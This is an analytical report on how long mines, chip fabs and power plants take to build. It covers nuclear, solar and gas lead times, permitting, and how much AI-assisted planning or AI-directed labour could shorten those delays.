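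TSMC planned to start building a second Kumamoto fab by the end of 2024, according to Toyota, a minority investor. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had delayed construction until local traffic improved, because a drive that used to take 10 to 15 minutes now took almost an hour. Work had begun by January 2026, and Wei expects production in 2028, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

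Rapidus, a Japanese startup with government backing, started building its fab in Hokkaido in September 2023 and aimed to have the site ready for the first tools by December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It made working test transistors in July 2025, 22 months after construction began. It has reportedly still not produced working SRAM, a type of memory that processors need, and is struggling with contamination in its cleanroom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. UDN's *Rapidus出師不利？* reported in December 2026 that Rapidus still plans to start mass-producing standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but has delayed its high-performance AI chips until at least April 2028. On that schedule, it will reach mass production at least four years after construction began, with more than half of that time coming after it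 made its first transistors.

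## How long do power plants take to build, by technology?

A battery installation can start operating about a year after its owner decides to build it, and a solar farm takes about two years. Recently started nuclear reactors took almost eleven years on average from first concrete to grid connection. Gas, wind, coal, hydro and geothermal plants fall in between. Every mine, fab and robot factory needs electricity, so industry could not grow much faster than its power supply, even in an industrial explosion.

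### Build times compared

The widest set of comparable figures comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Its *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a lead time, in whole years, for each kind of plant that EIA's forecasting model can build. Each plant's earliest opening year is 2025 plus its lead time, so the lead time seems to run from a firm decision to build to the first year of operation, leaving out earlier steps. These figures are planning assumptions, and real projects often miss them.

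The last column of the table below gives figures with other start and end points. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long it takes to set up a data centre's own power supply in the US, counting permits, design, construction and commissioning. The nuclear figure comes from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report (WNISR), an annual review overseen by the consultant Mycle Schneider, as summarised in LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026). It covers the time from the first structural concrete for the reactor, which the industry counts as the start of construction, to grid connection.

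| Technology | Plant size (MW) | Cost per kW | EIA build time | Measured or fuller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, large reactors | 2,156 | $8,255 | 6 years | 10.9 years, first concrete to grid |
| Coal with 30% carbon capture | 650 | $5,520 | 5 years | – |
| Hydro | 100 | $3,280 | 4 years | – |
| Geothermal | 50 | $3,282 | 4 years | – |
| Offshore wind | 900 | $3,711 | 4 years | – |
| Onshore wind | 200 | $1,712 | 3 years | – |
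| Gas, combined-cycle | 1,227 | $1,032 | 3 years | 42 months, permits to commissioning |
| Gas, simple-cycle | 419 | $1,158 | 2 years | 40 months, permits to commissioning |
| Gas, small turbines | 211 | $2,275 | 2 years | – |
| Solar farm | 150 | $1,484 | 2 years | 24 months with batteries, permits to commissioning |
| Batteries | 150 | $1,521 | 1 year | – |

The two sets of figures agree on solar but not on gas. EIA allows 24 months for a simple-cycle gas plant and 36 for a combined-cycle one, whereas Newkirk and colleagues allow 40 and 42. Permits and design probably explain part of the gap. The small difference between Newkirk and colleagues' two figures suggests that most of the time they allow goes to steps both kinds of plant share, such as permits.

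Even 40 months may be too short for a developer starting now, because Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. Their estimate can hold only for a developer who already has a place in the queue.

They also put a value on the computing that a data centre loses while it waits for power. Solar with batteries is rarely the cheapest option per unit of energy, but when they count the lost computing, a version that runs entirely on direct current is the cheapest in 85% of US locations. That share falls to 55% if gas plants are built faster.

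### What sets the pace for each technology

Crews build a solar farm by repeating a few simple steps. They drive steel posts into the ground, bolt panels to them and join up the cables, and several crews can work on different parts of the site at once. Batteries need even less work on site because they arrive in containers, so the crew mostly has to lay foundations, connect the units and test them. The standard battery system that Newkirk and colleagues model has 48 container units of 1.25 MW each.

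A wind turbine arrives in a few very large pieces, so crews have to build roads that can carry them. They pour a foundation for each turbine, let the concrete harden, then lift the tower, generator and blades into place with a crane. Offshore, crews need special ships and calm weather, and they have to lay cables on the seabed.

A simple-cycle gas plant burns gas in a turbine much like a jet engine and lets the hot exhaust escape. The manufacturer delivers the turbine nearly complete, so crews on site mainly have to prepare the foundations and connect the turbine to the gas supply and the grid. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so crews also have to install a boiler and a lot of pipework. EIA gives two years for both larger turbines and small ones adapted from aircraft engines, although the small ones cost about twice as much per kilowatt.

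A coal plant's boiler can be taller than most buildings, and crews weld much of it together on site. EIA's model allows new coal plants only with carbon capture, because of the emission standards in force in December 2025. A coal plant without carbon capture might take less than five years to build.

How long a hydropower plant takes to build depends on civil works. For a new dam, crews have to divert the river, dig the foundations and pour the concrete in layers, and then the reservoir has to fill. EIA's four-year figure may suit only modest projects, because it is for a 100 MW plant and draws partly on a survey of existing dams that have no turbines. A large new dam would probably take much longer.

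Like mines, geothermal plants require exploratory drilling. Developers drill to find out whether the rock is hot enough and lets enough water through, and the results from each well help them decide where to drill the next.

A nuclear plant has a steam turbine and pipework like a coal plant's, plus a reactor that must contain its radioactive material during an accident. Few factories can forge the largest parts, such as the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. The concrete walls contain dense reinforcing steel, and inspectors have to check the steel and the welds before crews cover them. A mistake or late design change can mean tearing out finished work.

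### How much nuclear build times vary

The 10.9-year average covers the 16 reactors that joined the grid between 2023 and 2025, none of which met its original schedule. The historical average is lower. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of the likely cost of fusion power, gives about 7.7 years for pressurised water reactors, the most common type.

Projects that stopped and restarted probably account for part of the difference. Most reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years had periods of suspension, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Those idle years count towards the average once the reactor starts up. As the industry's trade body, the association has an interest in making nuclear power look quick, while WNISR tends to be critical of the industry, but they don't contradict each other on this point.

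Reactors that start up in the same year can have very different construction times. In 2025 China connected Zhangzhou 2 to the grid after 62 months of construction, and India connected Rajasthan 7 after 163 months. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's speed to building standard designs in series.

China's state-owned State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation now aims to build nuclear plants in 56 months. Its president, Ma Yuanhua, described the obstacles, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Tips from China's 56-month nuclear construction schedule*. Suppliers may not be able to make enough of the critical equipment that takes longest to deliver. There are too few certified nuclear-grade welders and technicians to inspect the welds. Frequent design changes disrupt construction, so a board reviews every change, and the company aims to reuse more than 80% of its standard design from one project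 to the next.

Fifty-six months would be only six months, or about 10%, less than Zhangzhou 2 took. China has more recent experience building reactors than any other country, yet one of its main builders still expects a reactor to take nearly five years. Robots could relieve the shortage of welders, but it is unclear how much that would shorten construction.

American and European projects have been much slower. Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, began construction in 2013 and was due to open in 2016, but opened in 2023. In France, the power company EDF poured the first concrete for Flamanville 3 in 2007 and planned to open it in 2012, but connected it to the grid in December 2024. The reactor reached full power only a year later, according to Infodujour's *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (2026), and was due to shut down in autumn 2026 for repairs,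 including replacement of the reactor vessel's lid.

Lack of practice is one likely reason. LB.ua reports that construction began on 52 reactors worldwide between 2020 and 2025, and all but one were projects of the Chinese or Russian nuclear industry.

A reactor's full lead time is longer than its construction time. Infodujour reports that France now expects to open the first of six new EPR2 reactors in 2038. EDF had a cost estimate for them in 2021, so the lead time would be at least 17 years. Faster licensing could shorten the years before building starts, but construction would still take about five years, even at Chinese speed.

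The six years EIA assumes for large reactors is close to what China achieves and little more than half of the recent world average. EIA also assumes six years for small modular reactors, even though they are meant to be quicker to build because factories would make more of their parts.

### What the world adds in a year

Many plants can be under construction at once, so yearly additions matter more for growth than the time each plant takes. The table shows additions for 2025, mostly WNISR figures reported in Yeniçağ's *Güneş ve rüzgâr enerjisi küresel elektrik üretiminde nükleeri geride bıraktı* (2026). The growth rates are calculated from the additions and the totals.

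| Technology | Added in 2025 (GW) | Total at end of 2025 (GW) | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 510 | 2,383 | 27% |
| Wind | 159 | 1,291 | 14% |
| Nuclear | 4.4 | 369 | −0.1%, after closures and other changes |

An IEA research programme on solar power instead counted 690 GW of solar additions and a total of 2,960 GW, or growth of about 30%. At either rate, solar capacity would double in a little under three years. The world also added 104 GW of batteries.

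China installed about 275 GW of solar in the first eleven months of 2025 and 2.5 GW of nuclear in the whole year, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* (2026). Solar panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, so a gigawatt of nuclear yields about seven times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of solar, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026). Even so, China's new solar panels will produce about 15 times as much electricity as its new reactors.

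China's nuclear additions should rise. The country had 37 reactors under construction in 2026, totaling about 42 GW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026), and it had connected four reactors to the grid that year by the start of August. If each reactor takes five to six years to build, China will add 7 or 8 GW a year. This fits the forecast in IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) that China's nuclear capacity will reach 100 GW by around 2030, up from 64 GW now. Most of that growth comes from reactors already under construction. A decision today to build many more would have little effect on China's nuclear output before the early 2030s.

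Outside China, new reactors have not kept up with closures. Between 2006 and 2025 the world started up 104 reactors and closed 106, and LB.ua reports that 53 of the new ones were in China, which closed none. But nearly 90 GW of nuclear capacity was under construction in July 2026, the most in over 35 years, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026), an article on the IEA's latest world outlook. That is about 20 times the capacity connected worldwide in 2025, a weak year. The World Nuclear Association estimates that tripling nuclear capacity by 2050, as 38 countries have pledged, would require builders to start about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s.

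Wind and solar projects spend much less time under construction. Carbon Brief's *G7 falling behind China* reports that 758 GW of wind and large solar projects were under construction in 2025, about three-quarters of it in China and India. That is only slightly more than the 669 GW of wind and solar added worldwide that year, although only the 669 GW includes small rooftop systems.

Almost 40% of planned wind and solar projects also start late, go on hold or never happen, according to Global Energy Monitor research cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Solar, wind capacity growth slowed last year* (2026). The share of nuclear projects in trouble looks similar, with 22 to 26 of the 63 reactors under construction in mid-2025 behind schedule, according to pv magazine's *Record nuclear power output in 2024 irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). But the nuclear count is too low for a fair comparison,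 because it leaves out reactors that owners cancelled before construction, and some of the reactors that were still on time will fall behind later.

The United States adds far less solar capacity than China. *EIA* (2026), a National Association of Manufacturers news item on official forecasts, reports that almost 70 GW of new large solar farms are due in 2026 and 2027. That is about 35 GW a year, roughly an eighth of what China installed in eleven months of 2025. The US figure excludes rooftop systems, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

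### Why electricity is slow to scale

In models of a fully automated economy, output of machinery and metals can double within months, but doubling electricity output takes several years, partly because the power sector is already large. The US makes little machinery compared with what rapid growth would require, so it could multiply its production of machine tools without using much of its steel or labour. The whole economy already runs on electricity, so doubling the supply means building enough new plants to match the output of all the generating capacity the country has built up over decades.

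Solar output grew by 30% in 2025 and overtook nuclear output, according to Hangül (2026), in *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti*. Nuclear power supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity, so solar supplied at least that share. Solar's growth during the year therefore equalled about 2% of world generation. To double world generation in one year, solar would have to add roughly 50 times as much output as it did in 2025. If solar output kept growing by 30% a year, it would take about nine years to match today's world generation.

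Forecast growth in the US is much slower. EIA expects US generation to grow by 25% to 50% by 2050, depending on its assumptions, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that supports fossil fuels. Even 50% over 25 years is 1.6% a year. But EIA is forecasting demand in an economy much like today's, so its forecasts aren't an upper limit on how fast an automated industry could build.

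Power plants also need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity they sell. We can make a rough comparison using EIA's cost figures and an assumed price of five cents per kilowatt-hour.

- A kilowatt of nuclear capacity costs $8,255. Reactors worldwide ran at 83.7% of capacity in 2025, so it would produce about 7,300 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $370. The plant costs about 22 times its yearly sales.
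- A kilowatt of solar costs $1,484. US solar farms produce about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt, worth $100, so the farm costs about 15 times its yearly sales.
- A kilowatt of combined-cycle gas costs $1,032. If the plant ran 60% of the time, it would sell about $260 of electricity a year, and would cost about four times its yearly sales. After paying for gas at $4 per million British thermal units, it would keep about half of that money, which raises the ratio to about eight.

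A modern economy has around three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output. The power sector needs far more steel, copper and machinery than most others to add a dollar of output, even before counting power lines and enough batteries to run through the night. Gas looks like the cheapest way to expand, but gas plants need wells and pipelines, which also take capital and time to build.

Full automation would lower these ratios, because EIA's costs include the wages of the people who design and build the plants. It would reduce the cost of materials less, at least until robots also ran the mines and steelworks. Existing gas plants could also supply some extra electricity without any construction, since many stand idle for much of the year. Nuclear plants have little spare capacity because they already run most of the time, and solar farms have almost none.

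## How much of the delay is engineering work that AI could speed up?

AI could do much of the desk work in a large project even without capable robots. The time saved would depend on how much of that work is on the critical path. This is hard to measure because the usual statistics combine desk work with drilling, permits and years when nothing happened.

### The desk work in a project

For a mine, the desk work starts with deciding where to drill, known as exploration targeting. Engineers then carry out feasibility studies. In detailed design, they turn the chosen plan into drawings that crews can build from. A large fab has about 100,000 connections to its tools, so engineers also check the drawings for pipes, ducts and cables that would run through the same space (clash detection). Schedulers put the jobs in order, and buyers decide when to order each machine. During commissioning, engineers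 look for the cause of each fault.

Better choices of where to explore wouldn't necessarily shorten a mine's lead time, which starts only at discovery. An AI that found twice as many deposits of the same kind would leave the sixteen-year average unchanged. But geologists also choose where to drill after a discovery, to learn the deposit's shape and grade, and that work counts toward the lead time. Scheduling and ordering take little time, but mistakes in them can delay a project by months, as when a developer orders a transformer too late.

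### How much of the lead time it takes up

The table below applies the partial speed-up formula to the phase of each project that contains most of the desk work. For the gas plant, the early phase is Newkirk and colleagues' 40 months minus the EIA's 24 months. This is only a rough guide because the two figures may not count the same steps.

| Project | Lead time | Phase with most of the desk work | Speed-up if the whole phase took no time | Speed-up if half of it took no time |
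|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mine | 15.7 years | 11.9 years | 4.13 times | 1.61 times |
| US fab | 38 months | 14 months | 1.58 times | 1.23 times |
| Simple-cycle gas plant | 40 months | About 16 months | 1.67 times | 1.25 times |

The last column assumes that half of the phase is desk work on the critical path, which is a guess and probably too high. For a mine, the 11.9 years also include drilling and laboratory tests. Bonakdarpour and colleagues write that proving up a deposit can take years and sometimes cost more than a billion dollars, and much of that money presumably pays for drilling.

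Some slow mines had problems that faster engineering would not have solved. Goro, a nickel mine in New Caledonia, took 28 years, and Manalo (2023) lists funding, changes of owner and protests by local communities among the reasons. The Eagle mine in Michigan completed exploration and studies in about four years without today's AI. The average therefore seems to include a lot of delay that a mine with a good deposit and a willing owner can avoid.

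For a large US fab, permits alone could take up the 14 months before construction. Taiwanese builders finish permits and design together in less than half that time, so design probably doesn't need to delay construction any longer than that. Reactor builders who repeat a standard design, as China's do, have little design work left, so instant design would save them much less time than it would save the builder of a new type of reactor.

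### KoBold and the Mingomba copper deposit

KoBold Metals uses machine learning to look for ore. It says its best-known project, the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, went from discovery to development in about five years (Ajao, *KoBold Metals uses AI to hunt Africa's critical minerals*). That would be very fast compared with S&P's average of 11.9 years for exploration and studies alone.

But KoBold did not discover the deposit, which another company's drilling had reached in the late 1990s, according to Lester in *Mingomba*. Between 2019 and 2021, the geologists Jon Stacey and Elijah Mwelwa drilled four more holes, each over 1,500 metres deep. Their work produced a resource estimate and a preliminary economic assessment, an early, rough study of whether a mine would be profitable. KoBold invested in 2022, when Mining Technology reported that the project was already claimed to be the world's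 highest-grade undeveloped large copper deposit.

KoBold broke ground in April 2026, four years after it invested but nearly thirty years after the first drilling. It expects to start production in the early 2030s. Four years may well be quick for the remaining drilling, studies and approvals, but we don't know how long another owner would have taken from the same starting point.

KoBold's software put about a century of exploration records into a single three-dimensional model of the ground. The company then chose each new hole for what it would teach geologists about the deposit, instead of drilling on a regular grid. Caers (2025), in *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration*, describes how this works:

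1. Geologists write down several competing explanations of how the ore formed and where it extends.
2. A computer builds many models of the underground rock for each explanation, all consistent with the existing data.
3. For each possible hole, it estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty on average.
4. Crews drill the most informative hole, and geologists reject the explanations that the result contradicts.
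5. The computer updates its models and plans the next hole.

The early holes test the explanations, and later ones measure the deposit's volume and then its grade. Caers writes that at Mingomba this proved much more efficient than grid drilling. He also calls it the only significant use so far of decision-making AI in exploration. His research group at Stanford helped plan the drilling, so his assessment isn't independent.

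Drilling fewer holes also doesn't always save time. When a company drills on a grid, it chooses all the holes in advance, so several rigs can work at once. If it chooses each hole based on the result of the last, the rigs have to wait for one another. Choosing holes in small batches could save both holes and time, but it will probably reduce the time by a smaller percentage than the number of holes.

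KoBold estimates that Mingomba holds 247 million tonnes of ore with 3.64% copper. Nobody has published the independent expert report that mining codes require for such a figure. However, Lester writes that The New York Times reviewed KoBold's projections and a separate independent assessment, and that both confirmed the scale. So there is better evidence that the deposit is rich than that the mine will be built faster.

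Next, crews are due to start sinking a 1,700-metre shaft in early 2027. Resolution's deeper shaft took more than six years, and at that pace Mingomba's would take about five. AI-planned drilling doesn't speed this up, although a better shaft design or a faster sinking method might.

### Other exploration projects

*Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data* (2026) applies similar methods at Kogodai, a copper prospect in the Rudny Altai region. It combines drilling results with electrical measurements of the ground to find where more drilling would reduce uncertainty most. The paper does not present the result as an estimate of the resource, so making one would still require drilling.

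AI also depends on data that people collect in the field. According to *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium* (Whitehead, 2026), KoBold's software reads colonial-era drill logs to look for lithium in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its geologists also work in the bush with GPS units and tablets linked to the AI system.

Caers thinks poor use of data is a bigger problem than the choice of algorithm. A common mistake is to train a model in one area and apply it to another without testing whether it works there. Another is to smooth measurements taken at very different scales until they seem to agree. Both mistakes lead companies to drill where there is no ore.

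The way the industry raises money could also slow adoption. Small companies with one or two prospects do most of the exploration, and they often need a hole that hits ore before investors will pay for the next. This gives them a reason to drill where they expect ore, even if another hole would tell them more. Large companies have steadier funding, but Caers says they are conservative and invest relatively little in exploration.

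### Design work on fabs and reactors

For fabs, the main proposal is virtual commissioning, which Blaschitz of Exyte recommends. Tom's Hardware reports his suggestion but gives no figure for the time it would save. The idea is plausible, since moving a pipe in a drawing costs less than moving it in a finished cleanroom, but Exyte sells design and construction services and has an interest in promoting it.

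AI tools for designing chips could shorten the development of a new chip, but the fab that makes it would still need its foundations, cleanroom and tools.

Evidence from nuclear power suggests a lot of room for better planning, though it doesn't show that AI could provide it. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied five decades of US data and found that later plants of the same design cost more than the first, although costs usually fall when builders repeat a design. "Soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site, explained over half of one cost rise they examined. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

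These are costs, and a plant can go over budget without finishing late. But a site where crews produce a thirteenth of what planners expected will almost certainly miss its schedule too. Eash-Gates and colleagues recommend automated construction, designs that use less material, and engineering that copes better with conditions at each site. AI could help with designs like these before robots are ready to build them.

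### How much rework adds

Better planning can also shorten construction by preventing rework, or correcting and rebuilding work that doesn't meet requirements. Design errors, late changes by the client and faulty materials can cause rework.

Estimates of the cost of rework vary widely. *Measuring the Impact of Rework on Construction Cost Performance*, which used data on 359 projects, reports that the direct cost is often about 5% of construction costs. According to a summary by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026), earlier estimates reached 12.4% of a contract's value when they included change orders as well as quality problems. But when Peter Love analysed the costs a contractor had recorded, rework before completion averaged only 0.38%.

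Part of the gap must come from what each study counts. A change the client orders and pays for may not appear as rework in a contractor's accounts, and subcontractors may absorb some of the cost of their own mistakes. For the costs they cover, Love's records are probably more reliable than estimates, but they come from a single contractor.

If rework added the same percentage to construction time as to cost, preventing all of it would shorten a 24-month fab build by about three days on Love's figure, five weeks at 5% and three months at 12.4%. But the two percentages can differ. A badly placed foundation bolt can be cheap to replace but hold up the crews waiting to install a machine on it for a week. Rework off the critical path may cost a lot without delaying the opening.

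*Rework and schedule performance* studied delays directly by surveying 32 companies in Singapore and interviewing six experts. It found that rework was a leading cause of longer schedules, and that design changes, poor coordination between designers and poor site management did the most harm. AI could plausibly help with all three. But the survey is based on what companies believe about their projects, and it may overstate the role of rework because people tend to remember a mistake that everyone had to fix more easily than a slow month.

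Standard designs prevent some of the same problems without AI, because builders found many of the mistakes on earlier projects. AI would probably prevent more rework on a new type of plant than on the tenth copy of an old one.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei discussed these limits in 2024 in terms of marginal returns. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from hiring another pilot, and he argues that adding intelligence to a project similarly stops helping once something else is holding it back. He rejects both the idea that superintelligent AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

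His essay applies its five limits mainly to biology, but they fit industrial projects too.

| Limit | Mine | Chip fab | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Sinking a deep shaft takes years | Test wafers take weeks or months to pass through the line | Concrete has to harden and a reservoir has to fill |
| Need for data | Drilling shows how much ore there is | Test wafers show how many chips work | Geothermal wells show whether the rock is hot enough |
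| Intrinsic complexity | Ore grade varies between drill holes | Hundreds of steps can affect one another | Weather interrupts work at sea |
| Constraints from humans | Landowners and neighbours object | Regulators issue permits, and customers have to commit | Regulators license reactors |
| Physical laws | Deep rock is hot and under pressure | Transistors can only get so small | Solar panels produce nothing at night |

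The need for data affects mines most. An AI can interpret old drill logs very well and still not know the grade of the rock between two holes 200 metres apart. In a fab, the data come from test wafers, so getting more data means waiting for wafers to be processed. A solar farm needs little new data because crews have built thousands of similar ones.

Human constraints affect mines, chip fabs and power plants. Manalo blames permits for most delays at unbuilt mines. AI could help a company write a better permit application and help a regulator review it, but that wouldn't make a community accept a mine it doesn't want.

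Intrinsic complexity and physical laws seem to matter less for build times. Physical laws mostly limit what a finished plant can do, such as how small its transistors can be. Complexity slows fabs down, but engineers can usually work through it with more tests, so much of the delay is time spent waiting for results.

Amodei also suggests ways to tell whether more intelligence would help. He notes that the same few researchers often make the big discoveries in biology, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Taiwanese builders consistently finish fabs faster, which is a similar sign. Amodei also notes that researchers could have made many discoveries years earlier. Many copper deposits have also sat unused for decades, but often because of poor economics or opposition, which smarter geologists could do less about.

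Some of the limits may ease over time, as Amodei expects, if companies use AI to choose different projects. A mining company could use AI to compare many deposits and pick one that needs less drilling or faces less opposition. Caers similarly suggests that companies weigh social and environmental effects across all their prospects before committing to one. A power developer could choose solar panels and batteries over a reactor.

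But some of these alternatives take years to set up. A new way of sinking shafts would need new machines and underground testing. Amodei says the key question is how fast the limits can be overcome and in what order, but his essay doesn't answer it for industry.

### Could AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about what AI could do without robots. They imagine manual workers wearing phones or other sensors so AI can watch the work and advise each person in real time. AI would also coordinate many people on complicated projects and improve how whole factories run. They tentatively estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

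The estimate multiplies three factors. AI advice would make each worker about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. This gives 12, rounded to 10.

The worker factor is based partly on pay, since US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. But that range compares the lowest-paid workers with the highest-paid, and the gap between the average and the top is smaller. The factor is also based on studies in which the best workers in a firm, about one in 700 (three standard deviations above the average), produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. To reach that factor, AI would have to bring everyone up to their level, although some of their advantage must come from strength, dexterity and practice.

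The firm factor has a similar problem. Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, but some have better machinery. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that AI would improve equipment more slowly, which is why they use two standard deviations instead of three. Productive firms may also employ more productive workers, so multiplying the two factors may count part of the gain twice.

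They cite no study for the third factor, saying only that it "could easily be another 2X". Twice as many workers would need more tools or extra shifts on the existing ones. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for half of production costs, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by only about 40%. Multiplying this by the lower ends of the other two ranges gives a total gain of 1.5 × 1.7 × 1.4, or about 3.6 times.

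A large gain from better organisation is still plausible. Taiwan builds fabs in little more than half the time the US takes, with much the same technology. If productivity at US nuclear sites is really a small fraction of what planners expect, better organisation could make a big difference there too.

When estimating growth, Davidson and Hadshar assume the doubling time would fall by a factor of two to four. Their worker and firm factors together would make production six times as fast, but they call a sixfold cut in the doubling time aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

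Higher output per worker would also shorten some lead times much more than others. If crews built ten times as fast, the average mine would still take 13.6 years, but a US fab would take about 16 months instead of 38. Crews could reach that speed only if ten times as much work could fit on the site each day and suppliers could deliver materials and equipment in time.

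## How much of the delay is waiting for permits, grid connections and equipment?

For some projects, waiting for permits, grid connections or equipment takes longer than all the work. A new gas turbine, for example, can take four to seven years to arrive, longer than it takes to plan and build the rest of the plant. AI could shorten some waits more than others. A government can shorten a notice period by passing a law, but a turbine maker needs new factories to deliver sooner, and people who oppose a mine may never agree to it.

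### Environmental reviews

The US federal environmental review is one of the best-documented permit processes. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve or fund it. Most clean-energy projects that need a review are on federal or tribal land, cross it, or receive federal grants or loans. The review has three levels.

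| Level | When agencies use it | Legal time limit | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The type of project normally has no significant effect | None | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | The effect is probably not significant, or unknown | 1 year | Median of 10 months for low-carbon energy |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is likely | 2 years, or 3 for very complex projects | Median of 33 months for low-carbon energy |

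The medians come from Zapatka and Landau's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), an analysis for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon energy. They also found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions. Many of these covered administrative tasks or research grants, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten power plants avoid a long review. Larger solar projects were more likely to get a long review. But about 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, where most projects need no federal review.

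Estimates of how long a full impact statement takes range from about two years to four and a half. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. VerWey cites an average of 4.5 years for 2010 to 2018. That figure is higher partly because it includes the time between the final statement and the agency's decision, and because a few very slow reviews raise the average. Of 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, 542 took two years or less, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

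Like S&P's count of opened mines, these figures leave out anything still unfinished. They also include pauses, which can happen because an agency is short of staff or because a developer changes its plans or runs out of money. Agencies haven't consistently recorded these pauses, so we can't tell how much of the 2.2 years was spent on work.

Federal rules required agencies to wait at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but this last step took a median of 2.8 months.

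### What a permit is waiting for

Much of the permitting work is writing. The median final environmental impact statement is 447 pages long, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*, which cites the risk of lawsuits as a key reason for the length. Opponents file about 100 to 150 NEPA lawsuits a year, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, and a court that finds a gap in the analysis can send the agency back to do more. A shorter statement may therefore save months at the start but add years later if a court finds it incomplete.

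Other parts of the process don't depend on how fast anyone writes.

| Part of the process | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Document work | Estimating emissions, drafting the statement, sorting public comments | AI, or more staff |
| Fixed notice periods | At least 30 days before a decision | A change in the law |
| Field surveys | Counting nesting birds or flowering plants | Starting earlier, or reusing older surveys |
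| Litigation | A lawsuit over a gap in the analysis | A better study, or faster courts |
| Refusal | Ecuador revoking the licence for the Loma Larga mine | A different site or a different project |

Field surveys can add a lot of time because some plants and animals are only visible for part of the year. A developer who misses spring has to wait for the next one. Drones and sound recorders could reduce the labour, but surveyors would still have to wait for the right season.

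### Air permits for fabs

Chip fabs often face more delay from air permits than from NEPA. Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large new source of pollution needs one permit before construction and another to operate. The owner estimates the plant's emissions and shows how it will control them, then the regulator checks the application and asks for public comments. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* describes these permits as the main obstacle to prompt approval. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues less than 5% of US environmental permits, so a president has limited direct control over how quickly permits are issued.

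The rules can also slow a fab after it opens, because replacing a tool may change the fab's emissions and so need approval. VerWey describes how Intel avoided this delay at its fab in Aloha, Oregon. Regulators gave it a flexible permit that limited total emissions and approved changes below that limit in advance. Intel then made 150 to 200 changes without separate approvals. This saved it hundreds of business days without AI and with the emissions limit still in place.

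### Nuclear licences

A reactor developer has to pass an environmental review and convince the regulator that its design is safe. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles both. Developers can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or for a combined licence that covers both.

TerraPower took the two-step route for its reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the NRC (2026), it was the first commercial reactor the agency had approved for construction in nearly a decade.

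| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Years of preparatory work with the NRC |
| March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| May 2024 | The NRC starts a review that it expects to take 27 months |
| June 2024 | TerraPower starts building the non-nuclear parts |
| January 2025 | Wyoming approves work outside the NRC's authority |
| October 2025 | The NRC publishes its final environmental statement |
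| December 2025 | The NRC publishes its safety evaluation |
| March 2026 | The NRC approves the construction permit |

World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that the review took 18 months instead of 27. Those 18 months seem to end at the safety evaluation. The permit came two years after the application, and neither period includes the earlier preparatory work. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* reports that the process was five months shorter than originally scheduled. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that the environmental review took 16 months, the NRC's fastest of its kind.

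TerraPower's wait for its permit mattered less than it might have because the company spent almost two years of it building the non-nuclear parts of the plant. But TerraPower still needs an operating licence, NucNet reports, so it is spending money on a plant that the NRC hasn't yet allowed it to run.

### Changes at the nuclear regulator

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) until 23 November 2026 to rewrite its regulations. The order also limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and decisions on keeping existing ones running to 12 months, according to POWER, a trade magazine. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the NRC planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July and was working on six more final rules.

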